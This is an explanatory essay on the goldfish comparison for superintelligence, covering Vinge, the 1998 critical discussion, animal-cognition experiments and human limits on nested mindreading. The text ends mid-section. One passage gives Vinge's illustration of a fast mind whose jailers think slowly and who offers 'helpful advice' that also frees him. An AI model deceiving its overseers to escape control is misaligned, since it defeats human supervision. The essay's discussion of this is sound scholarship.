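# Could humans understand a superintelligent AI? The goldfish comparison and the evidence on understanding other minds

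## What the goldfish comparison claims

The goldfish comparison is the claim that a superintelligence would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond goldfish, so humans could not understand it. A superintelligence here means a system that far exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. People use the comparison when arguing about whether humans could supervise such a system, or even follow what it was doing. No system is agreed to be a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from related cases, including what animals understand about people, how well people understand one another, chess and Go programs that outplay every human, and the inner workings of language models.

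### From rabbits to goldfish

Before the goldfish version, Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of humans among the animals. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He reasoned that animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection works, because solutions have to be tested in the real world. Humans can simulate them in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

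That argument is about pace, and it does not show that people would fail to understand what the machines did. Vinge's case for incomprehension came from his other profession, writing science fiction. He reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology with some care felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer. He called the event the Singularity. The word suggests that something goes to infinity, but Vinge later said he had never meant that. He meant it as physics uses it, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. That sense still allows the future to be described, so it is weaker than the claim he used it to make. Yet when Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him what the term meant, Vinge answered that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

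Vinge's 1993 essay mentions rabbits, robins, chimpanzees and a dog. By about 1997 he had added a goldfish, in a passage that Max More reprints in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge imagined a time machine bringing Mark Twain to 1997. He thought somebody could explain to Twain in a day or two how the world now works, and that Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same tour "would remain permanently clueless". This comparison is better built than the one-line versions that followed, because Twain serves as a control. He also meets a world full of things he has never seen, but he catches up, so the fish must lack something more than information.

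Vinge used the goldfish comparison for years. In an interview of 31 March 2008, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He added that he believed more strongly than most people that nobody can see past the singularity. He used the Twain and goldfish examples together again in an interview with Wired (2012).

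Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, compared people who resist AI to goldfish in 2023. In December 2025 he extended the comparison to all humans and put the gap between humans and AI at a factor of 10,000. The 2023 version implies that understanding depends partly on whether people choose to adopt AI, but in the later version adopting it makes no difference.

### Faster minds and better minds

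The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, from one that is qualitatively better. Vinge had drawn much the same distinction in 1993. He called the fast kind "weak superhumanity" and illustrated it with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. As an illustration, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He acknowledged that the answer might be different if someone had first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

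The goldfish comparison requires an AI whose thinking is qualitatively better than a person's, not merely faster. If an AI is merely fast, some person could have taken each step of its thinking. A person with a slowed-down record could check any part of it, though a lifetime might not be enough to check it all. Playing Vinge's interview at a hundredth of the speed would not help a goldfish understand it. A number such as Son's doesn't show whether he means a faster AI or a qualitatively better one.

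Vinge tried to describe what the better kind might be like. In the revised text of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined minds that exchange thoughts at much higher bandwidths than speech or writing allow, and that copy and merge pieces of themselves as a problem requires. Readers can follow this description because Vinge had only human concepts to build it from, which fits poorly with the claim that humans could not understand such minds at all.

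In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines superintelligence more briefly, as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". This differs slightly from Bostrom's definition. Bostrom considers how a system performs in each cognitive domain, while talk of levels suggests a single scale, with the goldfish near the bottom, people some way up and the AI far above. The goldfish comparison is persuasive mostly because it relies on that single scale.

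### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the comparison is short:

1. Animals such as goldfish cannot understand human science.
2. The cause is a gap in intelligence between them and humans.
3. AI will open a similar gap above humans.
4. So humans will not understand a superintelligent AI.

The first three lines are premises and line 4 is the conclusion. Since this is an argument from analogy, it works only if "gap" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and "understand" means the same thing in premise 1 and the conclusion. Most of the objections amount to a charge that one of these words changes meaning.

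The argument depends most on premise 2, which has the least support. Goldfish have far smaller brains than people and no language, writing, schools or hands, and a single comparison cannot show which of these differences prevents them from understanding people. If goldfish fail because the gap in intelligence is too large, then humans would also fail to understand an AI that was similarly far above them. But if goldfish fail because they have no capacity for abstract thought, the conclusion does not follow, since humans have that capacity and will keep it however intelligent AI becomes. Vinge's use of Twain rules out missing information as an explanation, but it cannot distinguish between the others.

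Premise 3 could turn out false if AI stops improving before it reaches superintelligence, if it becomes faster than people but not better in kind, or if people become more intelligent along with it. Premise 1 is common sense on one reading of "understand", but on another, animals understand a fair amount about people, though not about their science.

### Four things "incomprehensible" can mean

A person who calls an AI incomprehensible may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

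*Unpredictability* means being unable to say what a system will do next, even if one can say what it will achieve. A taxi passenger may not know which street the driver will take but still know that the ride will end at the station.

*Opacity* means that people cannot explain how a system's inner workings produce what it does. Most people who drive an automatic car could not explain the gearbox, but they can predict what the car will do very well. A taxi passenger, by contrast, knows more or less how the driver decides (by the map, the traffic and the time of day) but cannot guess the next turn.

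In *practical incomprehension*, a correct explanation exists but is too long or complex for a person to take in. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a set of mailing-list posts about Vinge's idea, Damien Sullivan wrote that he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. People don't consider the aircraft mysterious, since engineers divide the explanation among themselves and each can follow any part they have time to study. Practical incomprehension comes in degrees, and people reduce it with notes, diagrams and help from colleagues.

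*Cognitive closure* means that a kind of mind cannot form the concepts an explanation needs, however much time or help it has. A dog can learn that the travelling crate means a visit to the vet, but its owner can never teach it what a vaccination certificate is for.

Vinge's goldfish is a case of cognitive closure, because it is "permanently clueless," whereas Twain needs only a day or two of explanation. When Vinge called the future "unknowable," he seems to have also meant that it was unpredictable, but neither closure nor unpredictability implies the other. The dog cannot understand vaccination, yet it predicts the trip to the vet accurately enough to hide under the bed. And a program's moves can surprise every expert, even though the experts may understand each move perfectly well an hour later.

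### Moravec's reply

One reply predates the essay. In 1982 Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, and the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec thought the change would be smooth and quite intelligible to those who took part. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, as Vinge recalled to Orban twenty-six years later. Moravec was in effect denying premise 3, since in his view no gap opens between the machines and people who enhance their own minds along the way. Vinge granted that this could make his own claim moot.

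Whether it does depends on how long the change takes. Vinge thought that if it took years, people alive at the time would probably benefit from intelligence amplification or advances in biomedicine. But he also took seriously a "hard take-off," in which the whole change happens in about a hundred hours. The prospect frightened him, though most of his friends thought it very unlikely. Nobody is going to enhance themselves to superhuman intelligence in a hundred hours.

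Vinge himself had raised a further difficulty in his conversation with Kelly. He compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of indigo dye, so dark that it looks black. Poured into a bathtub, the dye still turns the water quite blue. Some blue remains when the bathtub is emptied into a swimming pool, but in the end it is like emptying the thimble into the Atlantic. A being a million or a billion times larger than the person it grew from would resemble that person about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. If so, something descended from Moravec may well understand the superintelligence, but whether Moravec himself would is an open question. Moravec also had no answer for people who stay as they are.

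### The 1998 discussion

The first organised criticism came from the economist Robin Hanson, who felt that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test anything. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people, including Moravec, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for transforming human life through technology.

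Hal Finney challenged premise 1 in his post in the collection by Finney and colleagues, using insects as his example. Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, so it is not very informative to say that they do not understand people. Finney asked the narrower question of whether an insect's evolved model of the world predicts human behavior in the terms available to that model. To a fair extent, it does. Butterflies avoid large animals and so escape some of the humans who want to catch them, and lice, fleas, ants and roaches have long thrived around humans. Finney suggested that people might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about how a superintelligence will behave without coming near the full power of its thoughts.

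Finney's argument is a good answer to the charge of total unpredictability, but it doesn't address cognitive closure, and he didn't claim that it did. The insects also got their models through natural selection, in which those that made errors died. Humans would presumably want a less deadly way to learn about a superintelligence.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen who had sent Hanson comments, disputed the step to the conclusion. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to steer towards a good version of it. He thought they could know something, since people will build the first superintelligence and can therefore influence what it values, and a very capable system will tend to push the world towards whatever it values. People could then foresee the direction of events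 while having no idea what it would be like to live through them. He allowed that, in this last respect, posthumans might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. His argument requires somebody to know the system's values, and he conceded that a serious mistake could give it values nobody had intended.

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to predict what a superintelligence could not do. If physics forbids signals faster than light, a superintelligence could not send them either, and results in computer science similarly limit which problems any machine can solve efficiently. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans can state it and objectively measure success. In his replies to the commentators, he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are not attainable. He also discussed Nielsen's remark that humans and bacteria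 both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth. Vinge thought humans and superhumans might share the same territory in that way, and that people might even mistake the superhuman intelligence for another force of nature.

Sullivan rejected premise 3, arguing that no kind of mind is higher than one that can follow any computation. The physicist David Deutsch also defends this thesis, which he calls universality.

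Hanson objected to premise 2, and his objection has become the standard one. He argued that comprehension does not follow a single ranking of creatures, because the sciences of mind break intelligence down into many abilities, and goldfish lack the particular ability to think abstractly. Humans have that ability and also know a good deal about minds in general, so he concluded that they could understand much about minds far more capable than their own.

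Vinge restated this as the contention that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He wrote that he did not have "any killer argument" against it, though his intuition was that it was wrong. He also described how Hanson might be right. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and everything remarkable about the mind might come from an extraordinarily good unconscious intuition that coordinates vast amounts of information. People could presumably talk to such a creature, but most of what it did would be opaque to them and to the creature itself, much as people cannot say where their own good ideas come from.

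By this time Vinge had reduced his public claim to two points: creating superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. The second point is much weaker than "completely unknowable". It could be true even if humans faced only practical incomprehension, where correct explanations exist but are too long for anyone to read. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) found the new wording hard to object to and granted that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from human ones. Nine days later he stopped trying to hold the discussion to Vinge's own concept, because he had decided that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than that big changes will come once there are superhumans.

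The strong version survived the discussion, supported by an intuition but by no argument that Vinge thought decisive. He was still using the goldfish comparison in 2008, when he spoke to Orban.

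## What goldfish and other animals understand of people

The first two premises of the argument are that goldfish cannot understand human science and that a gap in intelligence is the cause. Experiments on animals can test both. No fish has ever followed a scientific argument, but some animals know a fair amount about people and the things people build. When these animals fail to understand something, low intelligence is only one of several possible reasons.

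### Goldfish driving on land

In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, Givon, Samina and colleagues (2021) put a water tank on wheels and let goldfish steer it. A camera above the tank filmed the fish, and a computer worked out where it was and which way it faced. When the fish swam up to a wall of the tank and faced outwards, the motors drove the vehicle in that direction. When it faced inwards, the vehicle stood still. The room was three metres by four and had a pink board on one wall. Each time the vehicle touched the board, an experimenter dropped a food pellet into the water, covered the tank and drove it back to the start.

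Six goldfish took part. At first they seemed to wander at random, but over the sessions they reached the board more often and by shorter routes. The sessions were two days apart, so this improvement is evidence against the popular belief that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds.

Givon and colleagues then tested what the fish had learned. Two fish started from new places and reached the board about as efficiently as before, which suggests they hadn't just memorised a series of movements. Boards of other colours didn't distract them. When the experimenters moved the pink board to the opposite wall, the fish being tested first drove to the board's old place and approached it several times from different angles before crossing the room. By the third attempt, it drove straight to the new place. In a follow-up, *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle*, the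 experimenters rotated the steering so that the vehicle no longer went where the fish was heading. The goldfish gradually adjusted their swimming to compensate.

The task was simple, since the fish could see the board from anywhere in the room. They learned nothing about motors, cameras or software, and only had to discover that swimming to the glass made the vehicle move. The fish could therefore predict what the vehicle would do without understanding how it worked, much as most drivers can with an automatic gearbox.

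### Archerfish and human faces

Archerfish shoot down insects with jets of water. In *Discrimination of human faces by archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)*, Newport, Wallis and colleagues (2016) hung a monitor above the aquarium, showed each fish two faces, and gave it a food pellet only for spitting at one of them. Four fish learned to choose the rewarded face in 2 to 14 sessions. The experimenters then paired the unrewarded face with 44 faces the fish had never seen, and the fish had to spit at the unfamiliar one. On average they chose correctly 65% of the time in the first round, where guessing would give 50%. The two fish that went on to a fourth round averaged about 82%.

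The fish might have relied on skin colour or the outline of the head, so Newport and colleagues tested four more archerfish on 18 new faces, shown in grey with equal brightness and the same oval outline. Average scores ran from about 70% to 86%. These were all still pictures seen from the front, and the researchers could not tell which features the fish used. Scientific American's *Fishy Smarts* reports a later finding that archerfish can recognise faces in three dimensions, and that Newport had suspected her fish recognised her because they took aim when she walked into the laboratory.

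A fish that can tell people apart knows something about them, but it may not know that a face belongs to somebody with wants or beliefs. Fish lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles much of human face recognition. So an animal can match a human ability using different brain structures and perhaps a different method, which makes it harder to rank animals by what they can do.

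### Dogs and apes reading people

Working out what another creature believes, wants or intends is called mindreading, or theory of mind. Dogs may be able to do this with people. If a person hides food under one of two containers and points to the right one, most dogs go there. *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (Hare, Brown and colleagues, 2002) found that dogs used such signals better than chimpanzees did, and that puppies with little experience of people could use them too. A dog may take the gesture as a message, or it may simply go to whatever is near a human hand, because hands are where food comes from. The dog gets the food either way, so success alone cannot show which explanation is right.

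The same difficulty affects studies of apes, though these are more cleverly designed. To pass a false-belief test, an animal has to expect a person to act on something the animal knows to be untrue. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films and tracked where they looked. In one film, a man watched an ape-like character named King Kong hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, King Kong moved to the other haystack and then left. When the man came back to search, he walked up the middle, so his path didn't indicate which haystack he would choose.

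As the man approached the haystacks, 30 of 40 apes looked at one of them, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed King Kong was. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, the man searched for a stone that King Kong had stolen and hidden in a box. Of 22 apes, 17 looked first at the box where he wrongly believed the stone was, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in fifty. Together, the two experiments are fairly convincing evidence that apes anticipated what the man would do.

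These results are weaker evidence that the apes understood why people search where they do. An ape could get the same result by following the rule that people search for things where they last saw them, which doesn't involve beliefs. Krupenye and colleagues concede this but reply that such rules don't fit the rest of the evidence well. Apes that have learned from their own experience that an opaque-looking barrier is see-through appear to work out that others can see through it too, which they couldn't learn from a rule about where people search. But at the time of the experiment, apes had not passed a false-belief test that required them to choose something rather than just look.

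A more recent experiment did require the apes to act. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, sat three male bonobos, one at a time, across a table from a man who would give them food if he could find it. A second experimenter hid the food under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. In half the critical trials, a solid barrier blocked the man's view, and in the other half the barrier had a window. In both cases, he then waited ten seconds, asking aloud where the food was. If bonobos keep track of what a person has seen, they should point more often when he hasn't seen where the food was hidden.

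The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the man didn't know where the food was. Across 24 trials of each kind per bonobo, the odds of a point were about three and a half times higher in that case. One bonobo, Nyota, also took a control test and pointed less when nobody was there to see it, so he wasn't just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that the study was valuable, though she would welcome tests with more animals. In her reading, "at least two of three bonobos" had communicated more with the ignorant partner.

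Critics soon offered two simpler explanations. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the window and point to the key without any view about what the stranger knows. A bonobo might likewise point because it has no expectation about what the man will do, rather than because it knows he is ignorant. They propose a test to distinguish having no expectation from understanding ignorance. An animal that understands ignorance should be surprised if an ignorant person finds a reward in one of 50 places on the first attempt.

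The other explanation is reward learning. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) points out that the practice trials had taught the bonobos that they would get the food without pointing if the man saw where it went. The trials with a window looked much like practice, so the bonobos may simply have stayed still as before. When the man could not see, staying still brought food only a third of the time, so they may have learned to point. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, which counts against the idea that they learned to point this way. It doesn't rule out habits formed earlier in life, and these bonobos were unusually experienced. One of the three, Kanzi, was also the only subject of *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, after training with four other bonobos was abandoned.

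These disputes are about how apes predict people, and most of the critics accept that they do, so apes are not permanently clueless about us. But the apes succeed where their concerns overlap with the experimenter's, such as food, hiding places and who can see what. A bonobo may well know that the man opposite cannot find the grape, but it does not know that he is testing a theory about bonobos. If humans were in a similar position with a superintelligence, they would understand the AI where its activities involved things they already understood, but could be unaware of its main purpose.

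### Son's factor of 10,000

Masayoshi Son did not explain what his factor of 10,000 refers to in the remarks quoted in RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. Neurons are a reasonable guess, since he was comparing a human brain with a goldfish's. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million.

That is a plausible number for a small fish. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) estimated from samples of stained cell nuclei that guppies have an average of 4.3 million neurons, about 20,000 times fewer than humans. In *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) counted all brain cells, not just neurons, and found 8.9 million in zebrafish and 101 million in trout. If neurons make up the same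 share of brain cells in trout as in guppies, humans have roughly 1,200 to 1,500 times as many neurons as a trout. The goldfish that drove the tank weighed over a hundred times as much as a guppy and probably had many more neurons. Son's factor is roughly right for a zebrafish but probably too high for a goldfish of that size.

Within a species, the number of neurons does seem to matter. The guppies came from lines that researchers had bred for large or small brains over five generations. Females from the large-brained lines had brains about 15% heavier, with about 12% more neurons. In earlier tests, these lines had been better at learning numbers, finding their way through mazes and avoiding predators.

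The number of brain cells is a poor guide to differences in intelligence between species. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has less than half as many brain cells as a trout, yet researchers have reported altruism and punishment in the species. Some other wrasses crack shellfish by carrying them to a rock and slamming them against it. Clever birds and mammals have a larger share of their brain cells in the front part of the brain, but Estienne and colleagues found that these tool-using wrasses do not. Instead, thick bundles of fibres connect that part to a structure underneath, and the researchers found no such bundles in trout. The way brain cells are connected may matter more than how many there are.

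The African elephant is the clearest counterexample. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. By Son's arithmetic, an elephant should be three times as smart as a person. Nearly all of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, against about 16 billion in a human's. A defender could sensibly compare cortical neurons instead, but that replaces the overall count with a count of the neurons that seem relevant to intelligence. Even the cortical count may not put humans first, since one estimate for the long-finned pilot whale is about 37 billion.

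We can't tell from neuron counts who could understand whom. Multiplying the human count of 86 billion by 10,000 gives 860 trillion neurons, but nobody could work out from that number what a machine would think about or whether it could explain its thoughts to a person.

### What animals lack besides intelligence

Goldfish lack language and writing. They also have no instruments to show them what their eyes cannot see, and they inherit no body of knowledge from earlier generations. Mark Twain had all of these before his 1997 tour began, so we cannot tell from his success how much intelligence contributed to it.

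One old experiment partly separates intelligence from language. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes how Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues trained two chimpanzees to use a keyboard of symbols. One chimpanzee could see which tool would open a box of food, but had to ask the other to fetch it. They succeeded from the second day of working together, but failed when the experimenters took the keyboard away. Without it, they were just as intelligent but had lost their way of telling each other what they wanted.

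Fetching tools, as the two trained chimpanzees did, is far simpler than doing science, but human history supports the same point on a larger scale. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without writing, and modern science is only a few centuries old. A laboratory would have baffled a hunter from 40,000 years ago, but his newborn child, raised today, could presumably grow up to work in one. The hunter and the scientist differ because of cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. Most scientists would have trouble making their own glassware, and none could rediscover all of chemistry alone.

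Cumulative culture can't be the whole explanation either. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a young chimpanzee named Viki in their home, much like a child. After years of teaching she could say about four words, partly because chimpanzees cannot easily produce human speech sounds. Later researchers therefore taught apes to use signs and keyboards. Those apes still did not acquire the rest of human knowledge, so something in the animal also limits how much culture it can take in.

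The two causes have different consequences for premise 2. If a superintelligence were ahead mainly because it had accumulated far more knowledge, humans would face only practical incomprehension. Cognitive closure requires the other cause, a limit in human minds.

### A difference of degree or of kind

People have long disputed whether such a limit separates animals from humans. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree and not of kind. The summary printed in *Science* with Krupenye and colleagues' paper supports Darwin's view. On this view, apes keep track of what others know and perhaps of some simple false beliefs, and humans do the same with more layers of belief, as when Anna suspects that Ben thinks she has forgotten his birthday.

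Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue the opposite in *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that animals learn a great deal about the things they perceive and how those things are related. In their view, only humans reason about relations in the abstract, apart from the particular things that stand in them. A child can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although the objects look nothing alike. Similarly, people infer causes they can't see, such as beliefs and physical forces, from what they can see. Penn and colleagues think this ability appears across human thinking, in analogy, causal reasoning and mindreading, and that language alone doesn't account for it.

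Their theory explains why the ape experiments are so hard to interpret. An animal without the human ability could still learn that others search where they last saw something, because that rule is about visible events, and most tests of mindreading allow some rule of that sort. The barrier experiments are harder for the theory to explain, because an ape there has to apply its own experience of seeing to somebody else. They may show that apes have a little of the ability, which would support Darwin's view that the difference is one of degree. But nobody has shown an ape handling the layered or abstract cases that most children eventually master, and Darwin's view needs to explain why the results differ so much.

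Neither side was writing about superintelligence, but each view has consequences for it. If the difference between humans and apes is one of degree, a superintelligence could be as far ahead of humans as humans are of apes. Humans would still understand at least as much about the AI as apes understand about people, which is more than nothing.

A difference in kind between human and animal minds could support the goldfish comparison or count against it. If humans have concepts that animals cannot form at all, an AI might have concepts that humans cannot form. But Hanson objects to the comparison on the grounds that goldfish lack abstract thought and humans have it. If the human ability to reason about relations is general enough to represent any structure, as defenders of universality would say, then an AI could not take a further step of that kind. Penn and colleagues' evidence cannot show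 whether the ability is that general, because it compares humans only with animals that lack it.

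## How well people understand one another

Even if human reasoning could in principle represent any structure, people have limited memory and time. Psychologists have measured how many layers of belief people can keep track of, how many variables they can consider at once, and how often they correctly guess what someone else is thinking. The other mind in these experiments is always human and usually speaks the same language, so people who struggle to understand it would probably struggle more with a superintelligence.

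### Beliefs about beliefs

Mindreading gets harder when the beliefs are about other beliefs. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* gives the example of David, who thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows there is a newspaper on the table. Readers and film audiences routinely have to follow more layers of belief than this, and for years psychologists thought that most adults could manage four or five.

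That estimate goes back to an experiment by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), which van Duijn (2016) reviews in *The lazy mindreader*. They gave 77 people five short stories with questions about each. Some questions concerned facts, such as why the post office had closed. Others concerned what one character knew or wanted, or what one believed about another's beliefs. People coped fairly well up to four layers, but at five their errors rose steeply. Factual questions that packed in more and more details produced no such jump, so poor memory for the story could not fully explain it. (Van Duijn puts the jump at six layers, because he also counts the reader's own state of mind.)

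In later versions of the test, a sizeable minority seemed to manage six to eight layers. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, suspected that the questions were too easy to get right by accident. The correct answer to one nine-layer question, which began with Frank realising what Betty wanted Brian to think, was "false". Wilson and colleagues wrote out the 16 shorter questions that a reader might answer instead after losing track of some layers, and the answer to 14 of them was also "false".

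The number of possibilities was another reason for doubt. Suppose two people are playing hide-and-seek with two hiding places. An onlooker who considers only what each player thinks has four possibilities to track. Each further layer doubles the number, so five layers give 64. In general, with *A* people, *L* possible beliefs and *R* layers, the number is *AL* × (*AL* − *L*)<sup>*R*−1</sup>. Three people with two possible beliefs give 393,216 possibilities at nine layers. It's hard to believe that volunteers sorted through that many before answering.

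Wilson and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in which a reader who lost track would usually answer wrongly. In one, a boy called Peter leaves his drawing in a box, and then his sister Mary, the wind and finally Peter himself move it while different people are watching. The reader has to choose from seven places to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The story stayed on the screen throughout. The same 66 people answered 80% of the old five-layer questions correctly but only 17% of the new ones, on which guessing would give 14%.

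The new stories had more characters, and one was much longer, so they may have been harder for other reasons too. Still, a second study with 60 new participants found much the same. Half had no help and got 15% right. The other half were offered £10 for a perfect score, encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and led up to the final question one layer at a time. They got 45% right. Since the help came as a package, it is unclear which part worked. Even with this help, most people got both stories right only at one and two layers.

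Practice can also take people further than their first attempt. In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good choice. But if everyone else has worked that out, 22 is better, and the same reasoning continues down to zero. Most people who play once pick a number between 20 and 35. When people play repeated rounds, their picks drift towards zero, because they start from the last result and only need to think a step or two further each time.

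An AI bargaining with people might need to consider what they expect it to expect. These results suggest that an unaided person would lose track of such reasoning quite early, perhaps at the third layer, even though every idea in it would be familiar.

### How much fits in mind at once

Nested beliefs are difficult partly because working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is small. Nelson Cowan estimates in *The Magical Mystery Four* that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in working memory. What counts as an item depends on what someone has already learned. In one experiment, people kept repeating the word "the" so that they could not rehearse a list under their breath. They remembered about three units, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had learned to treat as one, so learning the pairs let them remember more words.

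Remembering several things is easier than seeing how they depend on one another. Suppose a fertiliser helps tomatoes only in dry soil. Statisticians call this an interaction between two variables, fertiliser and water. If the pattern reverses for another variety of tomato, three variables interact, and if it changes again inside a greenhouse, four do. A gardener who looks at the variables one at a time will get the wrong answer, because each variable's effect depends on the others.

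Graeme Halford and his team used problems of this type in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), asking people to interpret graphs of interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The participants were academics used to interpreting this type of data, according to a summary quoted in *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Halford's team concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process.

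When it announced the result, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that a worker whose task exceeds this limit may fall back on a simplified version that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision. The danger is greatest under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances, and a person supervising a very capable AI could easily face both.

Yet people do understand things with far more than four parts. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) explains that they can cut a problem into steps, each simple enough to handle, or combine several variables into a single concept. Speed, for example, combines distance and time, so a driver who thinks "too fast" has only one thing to keep in mind. While thinking this way, the driver isn't considering distance and time separately. Much of science consists of finding concepts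 like speed that let people understand a complicated world with a small working memory.

Whether this helps with a superintelligence depends on how its reasons combine. If the AI chose a site for a power station by weighing 30 considerations separately, a patient person could check them all. But if each consideration changed the effect of all the others, and no concept grouped them usefully, a person could read the whole list and still not see why the AI chose that site.

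### Reading strangers and friends

In the studies so far, the experimenters wrote the puzzles and knew the answers. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes devised a method for testing how well people guess one another's real thoughts. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) describes how it works. Researchers film two people having a conversation. Afterwards, one of them watches the recording, stopping it to write down what they were thinking or feeling at each point. The other then watches it with the same stops and guesses what the first person wrote. Judges compare the guesses with the first person's reports.

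In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave each guess two points if it had essentially the same content as the partner's thought, one point if it was similar, and none if it was different. The men averaged about 20% of the possible points. A man could score 20% by getting one thought in five essentially right and the rest wrong, or by being roughly right about two in five, and in both cases he would have missed most of what his partner was thinking.

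Knowing someone helps. Stinson and Ickes (1992), as described in *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, found that male friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than male strangers did. The friends also talked more and had more similar personalities, but neither difference explained their greater accuracy. It came mainly from what they knew about each other's lives, which helped them follow a friend's thoughts about events elsewhere.

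When people try to work out what a stranger is thinking, most of the useful information comes from the stranger's words. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast gave people the full video of a conversation, the sound alone, a written transcript, or the video without sound. People who only heard the conversation did about as well as those who also saw it. Those who watched the silent video, and so had only body language to go on, did worst, behind even those who read the transcript.

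General knowledge about groups of people can help too. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. The researchers expected students who relied on stereotypes to do worse, but those students did better, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than expected. Students whose guesses stayed close to what a man was saying aloud also did better. Humans have no such accurate generalisations about superintelligences, and the ones they have learned from films are unlikely to help as much.

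Guesses about what people are thinking also tend to be more accurate when those people say what is on their minds, whatever the guesser's skill. Earlier researchers looked for traits that make someone a good mindreader and found none that reliably predicted accuracy. Zaki et al. (2009) describe more recent work suggesting that accuracy may depend more on the person being read than on the reader. If that holds for AI, how well people understand a superintelligence will depend a good deal on how openly it talks. The goldfish comparison leaves this out because it is only about the abilities of the less intelligent side.

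### Asking instead of imagining

People are often advised to understand someone by imagining being in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) surveyed 336 people for *Perspective Mistaking*, and about two-thirds expected this to improve accuracy. The researchers had expected the same, but they found no consistent benefit in 25 experiments, with tasks ranging from spotting fake smiles to predicting a partner's opinions. Across the experiments as a whole, imagining the other person's perspective slightly reduced accuracy, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

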